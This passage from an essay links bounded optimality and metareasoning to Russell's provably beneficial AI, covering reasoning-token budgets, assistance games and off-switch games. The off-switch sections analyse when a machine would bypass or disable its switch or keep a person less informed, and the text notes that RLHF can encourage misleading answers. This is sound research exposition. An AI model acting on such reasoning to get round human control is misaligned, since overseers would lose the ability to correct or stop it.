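Another result separates selection from bandits more sharply. An agent can solve standard bandit problems by scoring each machine on its own record alone and always playing the one with the highest score. No such scoring works for selection, because the value of a computation depends on all the alternatives. In Hay and colleagues' counterexample, the first option is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, the second is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, and checking either one lowers the agent's utility by 0.2. If a third option is worth 0, the agent should check the first option first, because nothing it could learn about the second would by itself change its choice. If the third option is worth 1, the agent should check the second first, since a bad result would make it switch to the third.

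Exact solutions are feasible only for small problems, so Hay and colleagues propose approximations. Their *blinkered* policy considers any number of further simulations, but only of one option at a time. In the two-bit illustration, it would account for the value of checking both bits. They tested it on problems with 25 options, each with an unknown success rate, and averaged the results over 1,000 trials. Across a wide range of penalties per simulation, it clearly did better than every other policy they tried, including the myopic policy and the bandit rule with a good stopping rule added. In a separate test with a fixed budget of 200 to 2,000 simulations, rules based on estimates of the value of information also beat the bandit rule at every budget.

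For Go, they modified Pachi, a strong open-source program. Their version used the value of information to choose among the moves available in the current position, and used UCT deeper in the tree. It stopped when no further simulation seemed worthwhile, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. They played it against Pachi's ordinary UCT engine on a 9×9 board, with 1,000 repetitions for each budget between 5,000 and 15,000 simulations per move. At 10,000 simulations, the new version won 64% of the time. The advantage was smaller at both ends of the range, because stopping early leads to poor moves when there are few simulations, and the saved simulations add little when there are many.

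A 64% win rate over that many games isn't luck, though Hay and colleagues had picked the stopping threshold by trying several values against the same opponent. They also measured the budget in simulations, which left out the time the program spent choosing them, and bounded optimality would count that time. Their theory is one of metalevel rationality, so the regress objection still applies to an agent that tries to follow it exactly. The Go program avoids the regress because it follows a fixed rule that takes little computation, and the test of that rule is how many games the program wins.

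### Learning what to think about

A designer can also let a machine learn the rule. Hay used reinforcement learning to improve tree search for the board game Hex in *Principles of Metalevel Control*, a doctoral thesis that Russell supervised. The learning started from UCT and found policies that beat it when the program could run only a few computations.

A more general method came from Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*. Its starting point is that the benefit of a computation, if one goes on thinking sensibly afterwards, normally lies between two numbers that are easier to estimate. The lower one is the benefit of doing that computation and then acting at once, $\mathrm{VOI}_1$. The upper one is the value of perfect information, $\mathrm{VPI}$. The method takes a weighted average of these and a third quantity, $\mathrm{VPI}_{\mathrm{sub}}$, which is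 the value of perfect information about only the facts that bear on the computation:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{VOC}}=w_1\mathrm{VOI}_1+w_2\mathrm{VPI}+w_3\mathrm{VPI}_{\mathrm{sub}}-w_4\,\mathrm{cost}$$

In the two-bit illustration, $\mathrm{VOI}_1$ is 0 and $\mathrm{VPI}$ is 0.05. Any average that gives $\mathrm{VPI}$ some weight is positive, so the agent will look at the first bit if looking takes little enough computation. The first three weights add up to one, so the learning algorithm has only three free numbers to set by trial and error.

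The learned policy reached 99.1% of the best possible score on selection problems with two to five options, which are small enough to solve exactly. It scored 0.654, compared with 0.60 for the myopic policy and 0.20 for a policy that always computed for as long as it could. The blinkered policy scored slightly higher, at 0.656, but it needs more computation and doesn't apply directly to planning several steps ahead.

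Callaway and colleagues also counted the time the agent spent on metareasoning. In their scenario, an emergency manager has 24 hours and one supercomputer to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado. The penalty is 1 for an unnecessary evacuation and 20 for failing to evacuate a city that the tornado hits. The learned policy took a few milliseconds to choose the next simulation, while each weather simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Even when they assumed a choosing time of 3.6 seconds, this reduced the number of simulations by at most one, and the policy did better than dividing the simulations equally among the cities.

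The scenario is hypothetical, but the method comes close to what Russell and Subramanian asked for. The learning algorithm chooses weights by their average score over many problems, so it searches for a good program rather than optimising each decision separately. But it searches only a small family of programs, and the designer has to provide the training time.

### Language models that ration their reasoning

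Large language models have made these questions commercially important. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each token (a word or part of a word) it generates takes time and money. The extra steps help with hard problems but are often unnecessary for easy ones.

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, used the value of computation as a training signal. They scored each chain of reasoning by how much it raised the model's log-probability of the right answer, minus a fixed penalty per token. The model wrote four chains for each question and then trained on those that scored above average. Two small Llama models used 23% and 32% fewer tokens than the same models trained with an earlier method that rewarded only correct answers, and were slightly more accurate. De Sabbata and colleagues chose the penalty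 so that it would be on a similar scale to the gain in log-probability. For bounded optimality, the penalty would have to come from the task, for example from what a user loses by waiting.

A later approach leaves the reasoning model unchanged and trains a second model to supervise it. In *MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a controller with 4 billion parameters reads the reasoning as it appears. At paragraph breaks, it can let the reasoner continue or instruct it to be brief, skip to the essential steps, or finish. Training rewards correct answers, with a bonus if the reasoning was short compared with other correct attempts at the same problem, and penalizes all wrong answers equally. Over seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and code, the controller raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoner by 4.7 percentage points and shortened its output by 53%. With a 32-billion-parameter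 reasoner that it had not trained on, it shortened the output by 46% on four benchmarks and left accuracy about the same.

This is a good tradeoff between accuracy and length, but the reward counts only the reasoner's tokens, while bounded optimality also counts the controller's computation. The controller is more than half the size of the smaller reasoner and has to read everything the reasoner writes, so total computation falls by less than 53%.

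Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, do include it. Their agent, built at Meta, has workers that carry out parts of a task and a controller that repeatedly reviews progress, lists possible next steps, judges which is worth the budget it would use and assigns the work. Model calls by the controller and the workers all count against the same budget. Dahal and colleagues compared this agent with a simpler one that had the same workers and budget but chose each step in a single call. On ProgramBench, where agents have to reconstruct software, the budget was 1,200 calls. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the model, their agent passed 71.5% of tests on average and the simpler one 63.7%. Their agent also scored higher in the other eleven comparisons, across four benchmarks and three models.

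At small budgets, however, the extra deliberation could lower the score. This fits the theory, in which the best program depends on the machine. The experiment compares two programs under the same limit, as Das recommends designers do, but it doesn't show that either is the best available. An equal number of calls also doesn't guarantee equal computing time, because calls differ in length.

Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, conclude that models learn to use resources rationally without being rewarded for economising. They gave models puzzles in which two of several variables determine an outcome. With few variables, the models mostly tested the pairs one by one. With more variables, they tended to switch to ruling out many pairs at once, which is usually more efficient. This change shows that the models respond to the difficulty of a task, but it doesn't establish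 that they chose the best strategy given the computation it requires.

Sharing a budget between tasks is a harder test, and models do badly at it. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. Each exam showed the points for every question and had a single token budget. The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given and spent most on the early ones. A question's points had almost no effect on how much they wrote about it. On the 20-question exams, the five smaller models made a serious attempt at only 40% of the questions on average. Telling the models to plan raised this to 54%, but they still didn't favour the questions worth more.

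Fan and colleagues also tried dividing the budget equally and giving the model each question separately. On the 20-question exams, all seven models scored higher this way, by an average of 5 points. Since the same hardware can run this simpler procedure, none of the models was bounded-optimal for those exams when it divided the budget itself. On 5-question exams, the models scored slightly higher on average when they divided the budget themselves. The seven were open-weight models and two versions of DeepSeek-V4, so the strongest commercial models may do better. Training might also help. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) train models to predict how much computation a problem will need and to skip problems that aren't worth attempting.

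Zhang (2026), in *Intelligence Under Time Constraints*, draws explicitly on bounded optimality and gives a small example of what it would require of such systems. Four blocks of text arrive over several seconds, a question about them comes at the end, and the answer is due half a second later. With 3.5 seconds of processor time, the best of the listed strategies is to index everything as it arrives, which always produces the answer on time. With 2.75 seconds, the program can't index everything in time and does better by guessing the question in advance, even though the guess is right only 60% of the time. In this example, the deadline and the processor determine the best program, without an arbitrary penalty on tokens. Zhang made up the running times and compared only a few strategies, so a real system would need measured times and a much wider search.

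## How does bounded optimality connect to provably beneficial AI?

Each program in the last section had a score to aim for, such as games won or exam points earned. Bounded optimality, as Russell and Subramanian define it, assumes that someone has supplied the right utility function. In the 1997 version of the chapter, Russell acknowledged that AI lacked techniques for specifying one. $l_{\mathrm{opt}}$ is the best program for whatever function the designer puts into the formula. Russell's textbook with Peter Norvig describes a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt, whose best policy is to dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again. A bounded-optimal program for this reward would repeat the cycle as fast as the hardware allowed.

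Russell's later work is about this problem. It aims for *provably beneficial AI*, meaning machines that we can prove, under stated assumptions, will serve human preferences.

### What Russell has said about control

In the 2017 Edge conversation, Russell discusses bounded optimality and controlling AI as separate parts of his career. He says bounded optimality and metareasoning are the work from the late 1980s and early 1990s that he is most proud of. By 1994 he could see that people might lose control of systems smarter than themselves, but he says he didn't yet understand exactly why they would fail. People usually made a comparison with gorillas, whose ancestors might have been better off not producing humans, but he found it inexact because gorillas didn't consciously design us.

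Russell explained in 2017 that a very competent machine may pursue an objective whose solution people turn out not to want, as happened to King Midas. Norbert Wiener had warned in 1960 that anyone who puts a purpose into a machine should be sure it is the purpose they really want. Marvin Minsky's example was a machine that has to calculate as many digits of π as possible and turns the whole planet into a computer to do it. A machine doesn't have to be conscious or hate anyone to cause this kind of harm. Russell says the alternative to solving the control problem is to slow AI down or prevent some kinds of system altogether, which he thinks would be extremely difficult because the systems are worth so much money. He also thought that if superintelligent systems were only five or six years away, researchers would not have a solution in time.

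Russell doesn't derive either idea from the other, but readers can still connect them. The simplest connection is that a better program for the wrong objective can do more damage, which is equally true of perfect rationality or any other standard that takes the utility function as given. The connections specific to bounded optimality come from the limits on what people and machines can compute.

### Inferring what people want

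If nobody can write down the right utility function, a machine might learn it by watching people. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Russell (1998) introduced the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), one use he had in mind was modelling people and animals, whose rewards are hard to specify by hand. The 2016 chapter cites his 1998 paper, but a citation is weak evidence that he saw inverse reinforcement learning as completing bounded optimality.

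Learning the reward has an advantage over copying the behaviour because, according to the survey, even a slight change in the environment can make a copied policy useless, while the reward function still applies. If a road closes, a machine that has learnt that a commuter wants to get home quickly can find another route, while one that has only memorised the commuter's turns is stuck.

Andrew Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. This set is always too large, because it includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Comparisons between options leave a similar ambiguity, which Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, illustrate with a machine that learns how much butter someone likes in a risotto. After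 30 comparisons, the machine ranks the recipes as the person does, but its estimated utilities differ from the true ones, because any function that ranks the recipes in the same order fits the choices equally well. The difference is harmless for choosing a recipe, but it matters when the machine has to decide whether a likely small improvement is worth the risk of a disaster.

Inverse reinforcement learning also doesn't specify what the machine should do with the preferences it infers. For example, a household robot that watches its owner eat breakfast should learn to make breakfast for the owner rather than eat it itself.

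### Assistance games

Russell answers with three principles in *Human Compatible* (2019), which Benavoli and colleagues summarise. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. It is uncertain at first what those preferences are. Human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

An *assistance game* formalizes these principles. A person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the parameters $\theta$ that determine it. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to two papers, one by Fern and colleagues (2014) and one by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell (2016). Because the reward depends on what the person really prefers, the machine can gain by asking questions but gains nothing by tricking the person into approving of its work.

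If the person's way of behaving is fixed, finding the best assistant is an ordinary problem of acting with incomplete information. One can therefore write it in the notation of bounded optimality, although this is an inference from the two definitions and not a formula of Russell's. Let $E_\theta$ be an environment containing a person with preferences $\theta$, and let $U_\theta$ be the score according to those preferences. Then

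$$l_{\mathrm{opt}}=\operatorname{argmax}_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}\sum_{\theta}p(\theta)\,U_\theta(\mathrm{effects}(\mathrm{Agent}(l,M),E_\theta))$$

The program never receives $\theta$ as an input and has to infer it from what the person does. So bounded optimality can accommodate an unknown utility function without changing its basic idea. The designer no longer has to write down one person's preferences, but has to supply $p(\theta)$ and a model of how people with different preferences behave, both of which can be wrong.

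### The off switch

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to keep people from switching it off because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the objective would remove this reason. In the game, a machine is considering an action whose value to a person, $U_a$, only the person knows. The machine has three options: act at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off.

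Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If the person never makes a mistake, waiting for the person to decide is worth 0.6, because the action goes ahead only when it is good. The machine therefore does better by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a rational person, waiting is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better if the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. They compare this to the theorem that free information never lowers the expected utility of a rational decision. The value of a computation in metareasoning rests on the same theorem, but the information comes from a computation instead of a person.

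If the person makes the wrong choice at rate $e$, waiting is worth 0.6(1 − $e$) − 0.4$e$, or 0.6 − $e$, which beats acting only when $e$ is below 0.4. For any estimated probability $p$ of at least one half that the action is good, waiting is better only when $e<1-p$, meaning that the person is wrong less often than the machine would be by its own estimate. With $p$ at 0.99, an error rate of 2% makes it better to bypass the switch. Sometimes we would want the machine to do this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

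A constant error rate is crude, since people usually take more care when more is at stake. In the paper's own model, the probability that the person allows the action is

$$\pi(U_a)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-U_a/\beta)}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable person. With $\beta=1$, the person is wrong 27% of the time when the stakes are 1, but less than once in 20,000 times when they are 10. If the machine's belief about $U_a$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

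$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U_a)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi'$ is how steeply the person's approval rises with the value of the action, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The second term is what the machine would lose if the switch were triggered at random, for example by lightning. The first term is larger when the machine is more uncertain and when the person's choices depend more on what is actually good.

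Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the machine was most useful when its uncertainty about the objective matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. They also point out that in their game the person's decision is the only source of information about the objective. If there were other sources, a machine might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

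### People are bounded too

To learn a person's preferences from their behaviour, a machine needs a model of how those preferences lead to choices. If it assumes perfect rationality, it will conclude that a chess player who overlooks a forced mate wanted to lose. A more sensible explanation is that the player wanted to win but couldn't search far enough.

Bounded optimality suggests how to make this precise. In the Edge conversation, Russell says many researchers now reinterpret apparent human irrationality in this way. With enough assumptions, one can show that people's mistakes are what a very well-designed program would produce on human hardware. Models of this kind are called *resource-rational*. A machine using one would look for the preferences under which a person's behaviour comes from the best program a human brain can run, with the brain taking the place of $M$ in the definition.

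Simpler models add random noise to each choice. In one used by Benavoli and colleagues, a person picks the better of two options with probability $\Phi(d/\sigma)$, where $d$ is the difference in utility, $\sigma$ measures how poorly the person can tell options apart, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The person picks at random when the options are equally good, and picks the better one 84% of the time when they differ by $\sigma$. This model fits a cook who can't taste the difference a gram of butter makes, but not a chess player who makes systematic errors because they never look more than two moves ahead.

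Laidlaw and colleagues compared several models with recordings of five people building houses in Minecraft. After three minutes, the people had finished 25% of a house on average, while two perfectly rational models, trained to build as well as possible, had finished about 80%. These two models were also bad at predicting the people's next actions. Models that only imitated the recordings predicted individual actions well, but their small errors accumulated, and the best of them had finished only 71% after 20 minutes, compared with 95% for the people. The model that matched the people most closely overall combined imitation with a search for good actions, and it had finished 26% after three minutes and 91% after 20. Five people is a small sample, but the perfectly rational models behaved very differently from them even on a task with no hidden difficulties.

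Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann raised a more basic objection in 2018, that behaviour alone can't separate a person's preferences from how they choose. Someone who always maximises $U$ does the same things as someone who has the opposite preferences, $-U$, and always picks the worst option by that standard. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two explanations are about equally simple. So some assumption about how people choose has to come from a source other than behaviour or simplicity.

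One can accept this and assume bounded optimality, which would exclude the perverse explanation, because a program that always picks the worst option is nowhere near the best one for $-U$. But using this assumption requires knowing the brain's limits. When someone who says he wants to quit smoking lights another cigarette, he may prefer smoking after all, or he may be unable to carry out his plan. A machine that gets the limits wrong will also get the preferences wrong. What people say and what psychologists know about addiction would help here, so the objection seems to me a reason to use more kinds of evidence, not proof that the task is hopeless.

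Designers are bounded too, so the same caution applies to a utility function they write down. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) treats such a function as evidence of what the designer wants. Designers usually have particular training situations in mind, and the function may have undesirable results on a kind of terrain they never considered. A robot that allows for this can be careful in unfamiliar places and still follow the function closely in familiar ones.

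### When the machine knows more

The off-switch theorem assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, which Russell co-wrote, drop this assumption. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the machine knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

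| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always waits, the user does best to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on 1.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the machine runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, which gives (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even a machine that shares the goals of a perfectly rational user should sometimes bypass the off switch.

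In this case the machine could solve the problem by telling the user which code it has. The user could then refuse both bad combinations, and the average payoff would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a machine able to communicate everything it observes can always wait without loss. With a more limited channel, however, letting the machine say more can make waiting optimal less often. Giving the user more information can have the same effect. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, letting the user see the full version number raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the machine then runs one of the two types of code without asking. A designer may therefore have to trade off the payoff against the user's control over the machine.

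Garber and colleagues also consider a person with more limited reasoning, who doesn't think about why the machine asked. Such a person can be worse off with more information, so a machine that maximises the payoff may have a reason to keep the person less informed. This result is uncomfortable for people who worry about control, because the machine's objective in this game is exactly right.

### Machines that can't compute the ideal strategy

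These theorems describe machines that choose the best strategy, which is often intractable to find. Garber and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard even in their single-round game. Real machines will have to approximate it, and a proof that an ideal machine would wait for permission doesn't guarantee that a real one will.

This can go wrong if the machine is overconfident. Suppose it assigns a 97% probability to an action being good, but is right in only 80% of such cases, while the person errs 10% of the time. With the payoffs of +1 and −1 used above, the machine calculates an expected value of 0.94 for acting and 0.87 for waiting, so it acts. The true values are 0.6 for acting and 0.7 for waiting. Bounded optimality ranks programs by their actual results, so a program that always waits in these cases is better than one that acts on its own estimate. This is an advantage of assessing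 whole programs, though it is an inference from the definition and not a result in the off-switch papers. The designer would also have to know how overconfident the machine is.

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in toy settings with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues, a group that includes Russell, built one in Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. The person sees the plan of a house, and the assistant has to infer what to build from the person's actions. An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, didn't help at all, because most of its guesses early in training were wrong and it learnt to do almost nothing. The researchers then rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. This made the problem easier to compute and helped slightly, but it also changed the objective. They warn that such an assistant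 could be dangerous, because it might stop the person from acting in order to do the work itself.

The AssistanceZero algorithm trains a neural network to predict the person's goal and next action, and uses Monte Carlo tree search to plan with these predictions. In tests with a simulated person, the assistant built 27% of the house. The simulated person took 158 actions with the assistant and 200 alone, and the share of the house completed rose from 71% to 80%. Removing the search after training did not change the results. Under bounded optimality, the version without search is the better program because it gets the same results with less computation.

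Real players also needed significantly fewer actions to finish a house with the assistant than without it. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human expert and 4.0 for the expert. When a player removed a block or two that the assistant had misplaced, the assistant often removed similar ones. This is good evidence that assistance games can work at a useful scale. It doesn't prove that the assistant is optimal, and the experiment didn't test whether the assistant would disable an off switch.

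Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards answers that people rate highly, which can encourage a model to mislead them. In their game, a language model would play a user with a task that the assistant doesn't know at first, and another model would judge after the conversation whether the task was done. For programming, the judge could be a set of hidden tests, so the assistant would have a reason to fix bugs that the user hadn't noticed. The assistant would get no reward for fooling the simulated user unless it also fooled the judge.
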